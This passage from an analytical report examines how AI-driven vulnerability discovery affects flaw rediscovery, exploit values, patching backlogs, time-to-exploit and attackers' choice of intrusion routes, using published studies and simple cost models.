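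The rediscovery rate matters for policy because the US government has a formal process for deciding whether to keep a flaw secret or tell the software's maker. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, officials acting in good faith would rarely vote to disclose the flaws the NSA holds.

### Whether flaws run out

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, asked in 2004 whether all this searching did any good. Publishing a fix also tells attackers about the flaw, and many users are slow to install it. Let p be the chance that attackers would otherwise have found the flaw, C_pub the damage from attacks after it becomes public, and C_priv the damage from secret attacks before then. Reporting the flaw leads to C_pub for certain. Keeping quiet leads to both kinds of damage, but only with probability p. Reporting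 therefore reduces the expected damage only if:

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If public attacks did $10 million of damage and secret ones $5 million, reporting a flaw would help only if attackers had more than a two-thirds chance of finding it themselves. If that chance were 12.7%, the overall share of flaws rediscovered in Herr and colleagues' data, secret attacks would have to do almost seven times as much damage as public ones for reporting to help.

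That is less far-fetched than it seemed in 2004. Rescorla cited observers who thought attackers' secrets leaked after about a month, but the exploits RAND studied stayed secret for years, which gives a spy agency much longer to do damage. C_pub, the damage done after a flaw is disclosed, is also small for a browser that updates itself within days. The argument against reporting is much stronger for a hospital system that nobody updates. When a reader objected that other people tended to find the same bugs as him, Rescorla replied that the extent of rediscovery was "certainly an open question".

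Searching for flaws could still be worthwhile if it used up the supply. Rescorla looked for signs of depletion in public vulnerability records and couldn't rule out that people kept finding flaws at the same rate for years. Even in his most optimistic estimate, finding half of the flaws would take about two and a half years. If the supply is practically endless, removing a few flaws makes no noticeable difference to attackers.

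Ozment published the main reply a year later, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*. Rescorla's records often gave the wrong date for when a flaw entered the code or was found. Ozment collected better dates for one version of OpenBSD, the security-focused operating system in which Anthropic's model later found a 27-year-old flaw. Two statistical models fitted the data, and both indicated that the flaws were running out, though he warned that other models might fit without showing any decline. In 2006 he and Stuart Schechter repeated the analysis with more data in *Milk or Wine*. The decline began later and was slower than he had first estimated, but reports of flaws in the old code still became less frequent over time.

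According to Ablon and Bogart, Ozment and Schechter found at most 0.033 reported flaws per thousand lines of OpenBSD code, or about one in every 30,000 lines. That is evidence that careful developers can make progress, at least in a program as well maintained as OpenBSD. But a falling number of reports can also mean that fewer people are looking, or that they have found everything their methods can find. Ozment noted that a sudden spike in reports may mean that people have started using a new search technique, which breaks the assumptions of his models, and AI search is such a technique.

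Dan Geer, who proposed that the US government outbid every other buyer of vulnerabilities, framed the underlying question as whether flaws are sparse or dense. Ablon and Bogart point out that a low rediscovery rate doesn't settle this, because two searchers may rarely find the same flaw either when there are many flaws or when each one is hard to find. Rescorla's paper calculates the chance that others find a particular flaw, assuming all are equally easy to find, as the number they find divided by the total number. Suppose other people find 50 flaws a year in a product that contains 1,000. A secret flaw then has a 5% chance of discovery each year. If AI lets them find 500, the chance rises to 50%. But if the product contains 100,000 flaws, the same increase only raises the chance from 0.05% to 0.5%, so an attacker's flaw is almost as likely to stay secret as before.

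### What AI finds in old code

Recent findings in Firefox suggest that people had missed a great many flaws. Pesoli and colleagues cite Mozilla's report that Mythos Preview identified 271 bugs for a single release, Firefox 150, 180 of them rated high severity. Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs from all sources in April 2026. Herr and colleagues' database search found 1,119 Firefox vulnerabilities from 2012 to 2016, or about 19 a month. The two counts may define a security bug differently, but that probably doesn't explain a more than twentyfold difference.

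A few weeks earlier, Anthropic's previous model had found 22 vulnerabilities in the same browser. The increase from 22 to 271 shows that a better searcher can find many more flaws than earlier results suggested, but it doesn't measure how much better the new model is, because the searches were not the same size. The best test of Geer's question would be to search the same code equally well every few months, fixing the flaws found each time. If the number of serious new flaws fell sharply, they would be sparse enough for finding and fixing them to make a real difference.

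Headlines about AI discoveries usually give the age of the bug, which is weak evidence of how long a vulnerability stays secret once someone finds it. If a flaw lasted 27 years, nobody reported it in that time, but somebody may have found it and kept it secret, or hardly anyone may have looked at that part of the program. Age is also counted from the day the flaw entered the code, while an exploit's holder can keep it secret only from the day they find the flaw. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that could expose websites' private keys, went unnoticed for years before two teams found it within days of each other in 2014. Anyone who had found it just before them would have kept the secret for far less time than the flaw had existed.

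AI could also lead more searchers to the same flaws, even if flaws are dense. Rescorla assumed that people find flaws in a more or less random order because different researchers look at different parts of a program. He acknowledged that if everyone found flaws in the same order, others would soon find one that someone had kept secret. Thousands of people giving similar instructions to the same few AI models come closer to finding flaws in the same order than human researchers ever did. Ablon and Bogart likewise warned that many people could find even deeply buried flaws if everyone used the same technique. Google already knew about one of the flaws in XBOW's Chrome chain, which is consistent with this but is only one case.

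Ellis thinks AI is already raising rediscovery rates and calls the 2017 range of 10 to 22% a minimum. He is probably right that the rates are rising. However, his evidence is that AI has made flaws easier to find and known ones easier to reproduce. This doesn't measure how often two searchers find the same flaw. The rate could rise a lot for easily found flaws in popular products and hardly change for an obscure flaw in a closed system.

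### What a shorter life does to an exploit's value

A simple formula shows how much this could matter to a buyer. Let u be the value of using the exploit for a year, after paying for its upkeep. Let r be the discount rate, which measures how much less the buyer values a benefit that comes a year later, and h the hazard rate, the chance per year of losing the secret. If all three stay constant, the value of holding the exploit is:

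V = u / (r + h)

An exploit is valued like any asset that pays a regular income but may suddenly stop paying. The chance that the exploit still works after t years is e^(−ht), and discounting multiplies the value of that year's use by e^(−rt). Adding up all the years gives the formula. The mean life of the exploit is 1/h, so RAND's 6.9 years corresponds to an h of 0.145 per year.

The table assumes that u is $300,000 and r is 0.10. Only the 6.9 years is a measured figure.

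| Mean life of the secret | h | Value of the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 6.9 years | 0.145 | $1.22 million |
| 3 years | 0.33 | $692,000 |
| 1 year | 1 | $273,000 |
| 3 months | 4 | $73,000 |

Cutting the mean time a vulnerability stays secret from 6.9 years to one year removes 78% of the exploit's value, though the exploit is no easier to build and gives the same access while it works. More searching by other people could therefore lower broker prices on its own.

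Shorter secrecy could also put some sellers out of business. If an exploit costs $400,000 to build, no buyer with these values would pay enough to cover that cost once the exploit's expected life fell below about 18 months. But AI also makes exploits cheaper to build, so shorter secrecy doesn't have to mean fewer of them. An exploit that cost $46,000, about as much as XBOW's award-winning Chrome chain, would be worth building even if its vulnerability stayed secret for only eight weeks on average. A spy agency would need a more reliable and stealthier product than XBOW's, so the vulnerability would have to stay secret longer for the exploit to break even.

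The formula leaves out two things that matter to victims. It gives the exploit no value once the secret is out, although attackers can still use it against anyone who hasn't installed the fix. And h covers only discoveries that end the holder's access, not those by a second attacker who also keeps the vulnerability secret.

### The half-day

In *Introducing the Half-Day*, d'Antoine (2026), who works in the exploit trade, thinks AI has already changed what buyers should expect from a zero-day. She uses "half-day" for an exploit whose flaw is unknown to the product's maker, but where leading AI models search the product heavily. She chose the name because such an exploit is already "halfway to n", meaning on its way to becoming an n-day. In the formula, a half-day has the same u as an ordinary zero-day but a higher h.

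She writes that many of the best offensive researchers have gone to work for companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, where they train models on skills that used to be scattered among separate teams. They naturally train the models on the most popular products, which they know best and which spy agencies most want to get into. A firm that sells an exploit for one of these products now competes with models that its former colleagues keep training.

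A researcher who uses an AI company's model to find a flaw may reveal the flaw to that company, and d'Antoine asks whether this could make the find useless. Running an open-weight model on their own machines would avoid this problem, though other people using the same model might still find the flaw. Buyers may also discover that several sellers are offering exploits for the same flaw. She concludes that buyers need to think about an exploit's expiry date much earlier, though she doesn't regard half-days as worthless.

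D'Antoine's firm, Margin Research, works in this market, so she sees up close what buyers worry about, but the firm also has a commercial interest in how they value exploits. Her main evidence is a steep rise in the number of published vulnerabilities in popular systems. That rise doesn't show how many of the flaws somebody already held in secret, and she gives no figures for how long exploits now last. The half-day is a plausible hypothesis about h that still needs a measurement. RAND's method would provide one if an exploit developer shared its records from 2025 onwards.

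### How buyers could respond

Buyers could offset a shorter exploit life by holding more exploits for the same product. Suppose the mean life is one year and a replacement takes three months to obtain. A buyer with a single exploit has a 22% chance of losing it before a replacement could arrive. With three, the chance of losing them all in that time is about 1%, which is lower than the 3.6% chance of losing a single exploit with a mean life of 6.9 years. So a large enough stockpile could restore the buyer's old level of security, if AI made the extra exploits cheap.

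The calculation assumes that exploits fail independently, but they often don't. Ablon and Bogart's interviewees said that as soon as somebody publishes a flaw, other researchers start searching the same part of the program. An AI company that searches a whole browser could also expose a buyer's entire stock of exploits in one week. Exploits can also fail before they are used. One developer told RAND that about half of its exploits stayed in storage. If exploits last one year on average, each has a 39% chance of failing during its first six months in storage, compared with 7% under RAND's estimate of average life.

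Buyers could also use exploits sooner and on more targets. The Council on Foreign Relations article by Max Smeets describes an NSA system called FOXACID that chose an exploit for each target and saved the most valuable ones for the most important targets. That patience makes sense when secrets last. Assume that attacking twice as many targets doubles u to $600,000 but adds 0.5 to h, because more victims means more chances that one of them notices:

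| Mean life before the extra use | Value with careful use | Value with heavy use |
|---|---|---|
| 6.9 years | $1.22 million | $805,000 |
| 1 year | $273,000 | $375,000 |

Heavy use cuts the value of a long-lived secret vulnerability by about a third, but raises the value of a short-lived one by more than a third. If other people's AI searches shorten secrecy enough, an agency that used to spy on a few carefully chosen people could have a reason to attack many more people quickly. Each victim would be exposed for less time, but there would be more of them. This is perhaps the least welcome effect of better searching by defenders, and counting the flaws they fix would not reveal it.

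The third response is to move to products that AI searches less often. The best-known AI searches have covered browsers, Linux, OpenBSD and common open-source libraries, where the code is public and finding a flaw earns recognition. Flaws in industrial equipment, office firewalls or software used mainly in one country may stay secret longer. Ablon and Bogart suspected that some flaws in their collection had stayed secret simply because researchers had lost interest in that kind of flaw.

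These refuges may not last, because AI search is already spreading beyond well-known products. Ellis cites FirmAgent, an AI system that found 140 zero-days in the built-in software of connected devices. But a discovery shortens an exploit's life only if a fix follows. Thirteen of the exploits in RAND's collection worked on products whose makers had stopped issuing updates. Ablon and Bogart classed those flaws as "immortal" because finding them would not lead to a patch.

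## How long it takes to fix a flaw, install the fix and attack the gap

Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until the software's maker has released a fix and they have installed it. Attackers also need time to learn about the flaw and build an exploit, and they have to do so while enough machines still lack the fix. If AI speeds up finding flaws and writing exploits but not repairs, more discoveries could leave users worse off for a while.

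Published measurements of these delays are hard to compare because they start and end at different events. "Time-to-patch" can mean the days until a maker releases a fix or the days until a user installs it. "Time-to-exploit" is the time until the first known attack, counted from either the flaw's public disclosure or the patch's release.

### From a report to a released fix

The delay between a report's arrival and its confirmation is the least documented, because Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found no dates for when reports reached the vendor. Pesoli and colleagues say this delay depends a lot on the evidence in the report. An engineer can confirm a flaw quickly if the report includes a file that crashes the program, but if it only points to suspicious code, the engineer has to work out whether an attacker could ever reach that code.

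Pesoli and colleagues also extend their cost formula to cover repairs. Let R be the total cost of preparing the fixes and T the total cost of prioritising, reviewing and releasing them. With the cost of generating reports (G), the cost of checking them (K), the number of candidates (N) and the share confirmed (s) as before:

Cost per accepted fix = (G + K + R + T) / (N × s)

In the earlier invented example, each validated finding cost $1,010, including $10 for the AI. If each fix then takes eight hours to write and test and four hours to review and release, at $100 an hour, the total rises to $2,210. Free AI search would save only $10 of that.

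The best-known figures on how long makers take to fix flaws come from Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days in widely used products. It measures the time from when it reports a flaw to when the maker releases a fix. In 2022, it reported that makers took an average of 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier.

For browsers, the team timed writing a fix and shipping it separately. Chrome's developers took about five days to put a fix into the public source code and another 25 to get it to users. For WebKit, the engine in Apple's Safari, the two delays were about 12 and 61 days. The figures are old, but at those speeds an AI system that wrote perfect patches instantly would have removed less than a fifth of the wait. The shipping delay is also dangerous, because attackers can read a fix in the public source code before any ordinary user can install it. The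 danger is greater now that AI models can turn patches into working exploits.

### Firefox and the volunteer projects

Mozilla handled the 271 AI-found bugs in Firefox 150 and made 423 security fixes in April 2026, which shows how much repair capacity a well-organised software maker can have. Pesoli and colleagues report that Mozilla built its AI search on top of its existing fuzzing system, which feeds the browser unusual inputs to make it crash. The combined system writes test cases, runs many of them in parallel and removes duplicates. It also connects to the bug tracker, the checks on each patch and the release process. A project without such a system would have to sort a long list of suspected bugs by hand.

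A volunteer project falls far short of that capacity. As a rough estimate, if each fix takes eight hours of work, the 423 fixes Mozilla made in April would take about 3,400 hours, or a month of full-time work for 21 people. Two volunteers who each give five hours a week have about 43 hours a month between them, enough for five fixes. At that rate, they would need more than six years to make all 423.

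Mozilla's total is a count of fixes, so it doesn't measure how long each bug waited for one. In the rest of the software that Anthropic searched, fixes lagged far behind discoveries. When Carlini and colleagues described Mythos Preview in April, they wrote that over 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found did not yet have a patch. Many of those findings were only weeks old, so some delay was normal.

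### When reports arrive faster than fixes

A project's backlog grows whenever valid reports arrive faster than it ships fixes. If λ (lambda) valid reports arrive each month and the project can ship μ (mu) fixes, the backlog B after n months is:

B(n) = B(0) + (λ − μ) × n

Suppose a project with no backlog receives 20 valid reports a month and ships 15 fixes. After a year it has 60 unfixed flaws, and a new report waits four months for a fix. If AI then doubles the reports to 40 a month, after another year the backlog reaches 360 and the wait is two years.

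Waits also lengthen as a project nears its capacity, even before it is overloaded, because reports come in bunches. For a simple queue with random arrivals and repair times, the average time from report to fix is 1/(μ − λ) months, where μ is the number of fixes the project can ship per month and λ is the average number of reports it receives per month. The table assumes a project that can ship 20 fixes in a 30-day month.

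| Valid reports per month | Average time from report to fix |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3 days |
| 15 | 6 days |
| 18 | 15 days |
| 19 | 30 days |
| 21 | Keeps growing |

Going from 10 reports to 15 adds three days, but going from 18 to 19 adds 15 days. Maintainers could therefore keep up with a steady rise in AI reports for months, then fall badly behind after one small increase.

The harm from a backlog depends on which flaws are waiting to be fixed. If a project always fixes the most serious flaws first, a backlog of minor ones may do little damage. But sorting flaws by severity also takes time, and an attacker may be able to combine several minor flaws into an exploit chain.

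The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes the backlog as excess demand that forces bounty programmes to close, as curl's did. Closing a programme may reduce the number of reports maintainers have to read, but the unreported flaws remain in the code, uncounted, and attackers can still find them.

### Patches written by AI

AI can also write the fixes. In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, the teams' automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source software. They patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Google DeepMind said two months later that its CodeMender system had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, and that people had reviewed every one before submitting it.

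Both results are more than a year old, and current models would probably do better. But 72 fixes in six months is 12 a month across all the projects, and reviewing the patches may have limited the pace more than writing them did. A reviewer has to confirm that a patch fixes the flaw itself, not just the one test case that revealed it, and that it breaks nothing else.

Whether AI patches save time therefore depends on how long they take to review and how many are good. Suppose writing and testing a fix by hand takes eight hours, and reviewing an AI patch takes two. If 80% of the patches are good and people redo the rest by hand, the average is 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.6 hours per fix. That 80% is about the share of discovered flaws that the DARPA teams fixed. The two volunteers could then ship 12 fixes a month instead of five. But if the code is difficult, so that reviewing takes six hours and only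 half of the patches are good, the average rises to 10 hours and the project would do better without AI.

Even the good case may not be enough, because it slightly more than doubles the volunteers' capacity, while curl was receiving four to five times as many reports as in 2024.

### Installing the fix

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, publishes a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited, and the biggest studies of patching track these flaws. Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report* covers the year to October 2025 and more than 13,000 organisations. According to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*, the median time from detecting a listed flaw to patching it fully was 43 days, up from 32 the year before. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws, down from 38%. The median organisation had 16 listed flaws to fix,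 up from 11.

Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* gives a median of only nine days. Qualys is a security company that supplied Verizon with data, but it measures the time from detecting a flaw on one machine to fixing it on that machine. Verizon measures the time until the organisation has fixed every affected machine. If nine laptops get a fix within a week and a forgotten server gets it after six weeks, the typical machine took a week or less, but the organisation took six.

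The nine-day median also leaves out machines that never got the fix. Qualys's survival curves include them by tracking every affected machine from the day CISA lists a flaw:

| Days since CISA listed the flaw | Still unfixed, year to October 2024 | Still unfixed, year to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| 28 | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| 182 | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 364 | 5.1% | 9.0% |

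Over the same two years, the average time from detection to closure fell from 32 days to 23.6. That average counts only closed cases, so leaving the hardest cases open for longer can lower it while more machines stay vulnerable.

Qualys blames the growing number of cases, each of which is one flaw on one machine. The number rose by 78% in a year to 527 million, while the median stayed at nine days. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) repeats Verizon's suggestion that the data may show a "speed of light", or a maximum speed, for patching by people. Abbasi works for Qualys, which sells automated patching and benefits if customers think people can't go any faster. The number of cases also exaggerates the growth in work, because a single Windows update can close several cases on a machine. Still, patching did get worse, since the share of machines left unfixed rose at every milestone.

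Patching time depends heavily on the type of device. Laptops and other ordinary computers had medians under 14 days, partly because they have automatic update systems. Servers and network equipment often took months. The table uses Qualys's figures for a few well-known flaws.

| Flaw | First known attack, relative to disclosure | Median time to install the fix | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follina (Microsoft's support tool) | 30 days before | 23 days | 55 days |
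| Spring4Shell (framework for business software) | 2 days before | 49 days | 266 days |
| WebLogic (Oracle's application server) | 71 days after | 125 days | 242 days |
| Cisco IOS XE (network equipment) | 30 days before | 232 days | 263 days |
| ActiveMQ (messaging between programs) | 15 days before | 530 days | 459 days |

WebLogic's users had more than two months' warning, but most still hadn't installed the fix when the attacks began. Official deadlines don't always help either. In April 2024 CISA gave federal civilian agencies seven days to deal with a flaw in Cisco's firewalls. Tenable (2025) found that the government sector took an average of 116 days, which made it one of the three fastest sectors. Tenable's category may include bodies that the deadline didn't cover, so federal agencies may not have been that late.

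### How time-to-exploit became negative

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, estimates that the mean time-to-exploit in 2025 was −7 days (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). Time-to-exploit is the number of days from the maker's release of a patch to the first known attack, so an attack a week before the patch counts as −7. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the mean was 63 days in 2018 and −1 in 2024.

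The mean time-to-exploit combines zero-days, whose times are always negative, with n-days, whose times are positive. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024) gives the mix for an earlier year. Of 138 exploited flaws that became public in 2023, attackers used 97 before a patch existed and 41 only afterwards.

A change in the mix of zero-days and n-days can move the mean even if nobody gets faster. For example, if attackers always used zero-days 16 days before the patch and n-days 14 days after it, the mean would be −1 day with five zero-days in every ten flaws and −7 days with seven. The whole change between 2024 and 2025 could therefore have come from attackers using more zero-days, even if no one turned patches into exploits any sooner.

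A few extreme cases can also move the mean. Qualys lists a Windows flaw that attackers used 182 days before disclosure. In a sample of 112 flaws, the number Google analysed for 2024, that case would lower the mean by about a day and a half. The mean also falls when investigators search old records more thoroughly, because they find earlier attacks.

The results also depend on which flaws are counted. VulnCheck, a company whose list of exploited flaws is broader than CISA's, found that attackers had used 32% of the flaws it added in the first half of 2025 on or before the day they were published. In Mandiant's 2023 sample, about 70% were zero-days. The two firms measure from different events, but most of the difference probably comes from Mandiant tracking fewer and more serious attacks.

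So the figure of −7 days is poor evidence of how fast AI lets attackers exploit a new patch. Also, most of the fall from 63 days had happened by 2024, before AI models could reliably write exploits. Kutscher says Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI".

The evidence from 2026 is more suggestive. Rapid7, another security company, found that attackers exploited high-severity flaws within three days on average in the third quarter, but it saw AI in only 8% of the incidents it tracked (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). Attackers don't usually reveal how they wrote an exploit, so the true share could be much higher. In November, Google and Mandiant reported an AI framework that exploits patched flaws without human input (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*).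 IT Brew's *By the numbers* quotes Verizon's announcement that AI is shrinking defenders' time "from months to mere hours". Some attacks are that fast, but the published averages are still in days.

Patching is still useful when the mean is negative. In July 2025 at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint as a zero-day, before any patch was available, and Help Net Security reports that three more began after the patches came out. Installing the patches promptly would have stopped those three from using the flaw.

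### How much faster exploits add to exposure

A simple formula combines the attackers' speed with the users'. Suppose that half the remaining machines install a fix every m days, so that after s days the unpatched share is 2^(−s/m). Attacks start t days after the fix comes out. Adding up the unpatched share from day t onwards gives the average number of days that a machine spends both unpatched and under threat:

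Exposure per machine = (m / ln 2) × 2^(−t/m)

All the values in the table are assumed, and the results are in days.

| Half the remaining machines install the fix every | Attacks start on day 60 | Attacks start on day 5 | Attacks start at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | under 0.1 | 6 | 10 |
| 15 days | 1 | 17 | 22 |
| 30 days | 11 | 39 | 43 |
| 90 days | 82 | 125 | 130 |

With m at 30 days, moving the first attack from day 60 to day 5 raises exposure from about 11 days to 39. Having an exploit ready the moment the fix appears would add fewer than five more days. Halving m to 15 days, with the first attack still on day 5, would cut exposure from 39 days to 17. So if attackers already need only a few days, how quickly users install fixes matters much more than whether AI speeds up exploit writing further.

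This limit on attackers' speed applies only to n-days. For a zero-day, every machine is exposed until the fix arrives, so total exposure is the days attackers had before the fix plus m / ln 2. With a week's head start and m at 30 days, that is about 50 days.

Assuming a constant m also underestimates how long the slowest machines stay unpatched. In Qualys's latest curve, the unpatched share halved about every three weeks in the first month after CISA's listing. Between day 182 and day 364, it fell at a pace that would take about ten months to halve it. Interpolating between Qualys's milestones gives an average of roughly 68 days unpatched per case in the first year, about 52 of them after day 28. If the first month's pace had continued, the average would have been about 27 days. Most of the exposure therefore comes from the minority of machines that take months to patch, and getting the fast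 majority to patch a little sooner would hardly reduce it.

Qualys makes a similar calculation for Follina, which affected about 400 machines at the average organisation. Those machines were exposed for a combined 33,000 days or so. About 36% of that exposure came before disclosure, 19% in the next 23 days and 44% after that.

These totals wrongly treat every day of exposure as equally dangerous. Before disclosure, attackers were using Follina against selected targets, including Tibetan organisations. Months later, ransomware gangs and other criminals were using it too. An unpatched machine at an ordinary company was probably in more danger during the later period, so the 44% matters more than its size suggests. The totals also include machines that a firewall or another control already protected. Qualys notes that many unpatched flaws cannot be exploited where they are.

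### The BeyondTrust flaw

Even when AI helps a defender find a flaw first, attackers can exploit it within days of disclosure. An AI research agent called Hacktron found CVE-2026-1731, a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access products, which companies use to give support staff and administrators access to their systems. The flaw let an attacker run commands without logging in. Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that one group was exploiting it within four days of public disclosure and five more within seven. The attackers gave themselves higher privileges, stole data and installed malicious software, including cryptocurrency miners.

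If a fix is available on the day of disclosure and half the remaining customers install it every 30 days, 91% are still vulnerable on day 4 and 85% on day 7. If automatic updates reduce this halving time, m, to two days, the shares fall to 25% and 9%. Attackers would move equally fast in both cases but find far fewer victims in the second.

By Rescorla's test, Hacktron probably helped by reporting the flaw, because attackers might well have found it themselves and done serious damage in secret. BeyondTrust's products give access to a company's most sensitive systems, and six groups wanted the exploit enough to use it within a week. If one of them had found the flaw first, customers would have had no fix to install.

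It is less clear whether AI helped the attackers in this case, because Google's researchers describe its role only in the discovery. More generally, they think it "possible" that attackers are using AI to analyse patches and announcements, which would fit their finding that most of the growth in exploitation in 2026 came from n-days. But a flaw that lets anyone run commands without a password is often easy to exploit by hand, so the attackers could have exploited this one within four days without AI.

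### Organisations that patch late

Murphy and Stone expect cheap AI labour to bring more attackers, and faster exploits to give organisations that patch late less time to install fixes. They conclude that these organisations can't make themselves safe by matching the pace of today's best defenders, because even that will be too slow.

Under the exposure formula, an organisation with an m of 15 days has about one day of exposure if attacks start on day 60, but 17 days if they start on day 5. To get back to about one day, it would have to cut m to three days, a pace five times as fast.

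Late patching tends to come with other weaknesses. In the UK survey that Murphy and Stone cite, only 40% of businesses had adopted two-factor authentication, and only 19% had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year. An attacker who gets into such a company through an unpatched flaw will probably face fewer defenses inside. Companies also tend to increase their security spending only after a successful attack, and rarely have to pay for the harm to customers whose data they lose, so AI will probably do damage before late patchers change their habits.

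The survey may overstate the problem because it counts businesses, not machines. Many small firms have no policy on updates but do most of their work on phones and online services that update themselves. The worst exposure is more likely to be at organisations that run their own servers, firewalls and old specialised software. Murphy and Stone put more weight on these organisations, which is consistent with Qualys's figures for servers and network equipment.

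Attackers have time to reach these organisations through old flaws. *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (Schneier on Security, 2024) quotes a joint advisory in which government agencies found that attackers have the most success with a flaw within two years of its disclosure. An exploit that AI writes in an afternoon may therefore remain useful to attackers for a long time.

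### Objections to faster automatic patching

Automatic updates could get fixes installed sooner, but companies have good reasons to be wary of them, because an update can stop a machine from working. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. The update reached customers automatically, although it changed security software rather than fixing a vulnerability. Hospitals and factories may also need to schedule downtime before they can restart a server.

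Testing an update first is sensible if attackers are slow. If an update has a 1% chance of breaking a machine, at a cost of $1,000, and two weeks of testing would cut that chance to 0.1%, testing saves an average of $9 per machine. The delay adds no risk if attacks start on day 60, but it leaves the machine exposed for nine days if they start on day 5. In that case, if a successful attack would cost $100,000, testing is worthwhile only if an unpatched machine has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of being compromised each day. That may be true of a computer deep inside a company's network, but it is unlikely for a firewall with a flaw that several groups are already exploiting.

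A company can partly avoid this dilemma by updating a few machines first, watching them for several hours and then updating the rest. This would catch a fault that crashes every machine, but not one that appears only under heavy use at the end of the month.

Fixes can also introduce new vulnerabilities, as Murphy and Stone note. This danger grows if AI writes many more patches and people spend less time reviewing each one. Automatic update systems are also valuable targets, because whoever controls one can install anything on every customer's machine. In 2020 Russian spies put malicious code into an update for SolarWinds' network software, and about 18,000 customers downloaded it. Faster updating could have let the spies reach those customers sooner.

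Some security teams prefer to patch fewer flaws, but patch them quickly. Qualys found that only 357 (0.74%) of the 48,172 vulnerabilities made public in 2025 could be exploited remotely, were already being used by attackers and had working exploit code available publicly. Where patching is slow, a company can block the attack traffic or disconnect the vulnerable machine from the network until it has the fix. These may be the only options for a zero-day.

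Fixing flaws this selectively works only while attackers are selective too. Attackers have left most flaws alone partly because writing an exploit took skilled work, and AI now does some of that work for a few hundred dollars. A flaw that nobody exploited in 2025 could be worth exploiting in 2027, and companies that put off fixing it because the risk was low would still have it on their machines.

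## How cheaper exploits change what attackers do

An attacker who wants a hospital's patient records may not need an exploit. She could buy an employee's stolen password, phone the IT help desk pretending to be a doctor who can't log in, or bribe somebody who works there. Pesoli and colleagues point out that attackers switch between these routes, so cheaper bug-finding doesn't increase attacks in proportion. A cheaper exploit changes an attacker's choice only if it becomes the cheapest reliable way in.

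### How attackers get in now

Kutscher gives each route's share of the break-ins that Mandiant investigated in 2025, excluding cases where the route was unknown. The second column, from SecurityWeek, covers break-ins to cloud services. A dash means the source gives no separate figure.

| Route | All break-ins | Cloud break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 32% | 6% |
| Voice phishing (deceiving somebody by phone) | 11% | 23% |
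| Foothold left by another attacker | 10% | – |
| Stolen password | 9% | 16% |
| Malicious or hacked website | 8% | – |
| Email phishing | 6% | 15% |
| Insider | 6% | 14% |
| Supplier or other third party | 5% | 17% |
| Other | 13% | – |

Exploits are the most common way in, but they started only 32% of the break-ins in Mandiant's data. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because some of the footholds that attackers took over from other attackers must have started with an exploit. Mandiant also counts only flaws with a CVE number, which leaves out mistakes in a company's own website.

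Verizon's latest report gives a similar share for exploits, at 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier, according to Security Point Break (2026). Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that stolen passwords fell to 13%, losing first place for the first time in the report's 19-year history. Part of that fall is due to a change in method. According to TechTarget, Verizon now has a separate category for pretexting, in which an attacker deceives somebody in a live conversation, and it accounts for 6% of breaches. Stolen passwords and pretexting together would make up 19%, still well below exploits.

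Mandiant's share for exploits hardly changed from 33% in 2024, while Verizon's rose by half. Verizon's researchers think the rise has more to do with organisations falling behind on patching than with AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026). Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability exploitation now primary origin of data breaches* adds that Verizon collected its data before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Mandiant's 2025 cases also predate the announcement, so both sets of figures are a baseline from before exploits became much cheaper to write.

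Attackers change routes when one stops working well. Email phishing fell from 22% of Mandiant's cases in 2022 to 6% in 2025, while voice phishing rose to become the second most common route. Some of the change may have come from Mandiant separating the two more carefully in 2025.

### When an exploit becomes the cheapest route

To compare routes, one needs the cost of each successful break-in. Let C be the cost of obtaining the exploit, N the number of targets, p the chance that an attempt succeeds and c the cost of each attempt. Then:

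Cost per successful break-in = C / (N × p) + c / p

The first term shrinks as the attacker spreads the cost of the exploit over more targets. The table uses assumed values of 2% for p and $500 for c for an exploit. Trying a stolen password is assumed to cost $400 and work 1% of the time, with no upfront cost, so each success costs $40,000 on average for any number of targets.

| Targets | With a $100,000 exploit | With a $5,000 exploit | With stolen passwords |
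|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $525,000 | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| 100 | $75,000 | $27,500 | $40,000 |
| 1,000 | $30,000 | $25,250 | $40,000 |

At either exploit price, an attacker with 10 targets would use passwords and one with 1,000 targets would use the exploit. Only the attacker with 100 targets would switch from passwords to the exploit at the lower price. Halving the price to $50,000 would not make that attacker switch, because for them the exploit is cheaper than passwords only below $30,000.

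If passwords worked 2% of the time, each successful attack would cost $20,000, and an attack using an exploit would cost more even if the exploit were free. AI may well lower the cost of password attacks too. ITPro describes a criminal who used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a mass password-stealing campaign in under six hours, on a scale usually associated with larger groups. If AI makes stealing passwords cheaper as fast as it makes exploits cheaper, attackers could do much more harm without switching methods.

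### The break-even number of targets

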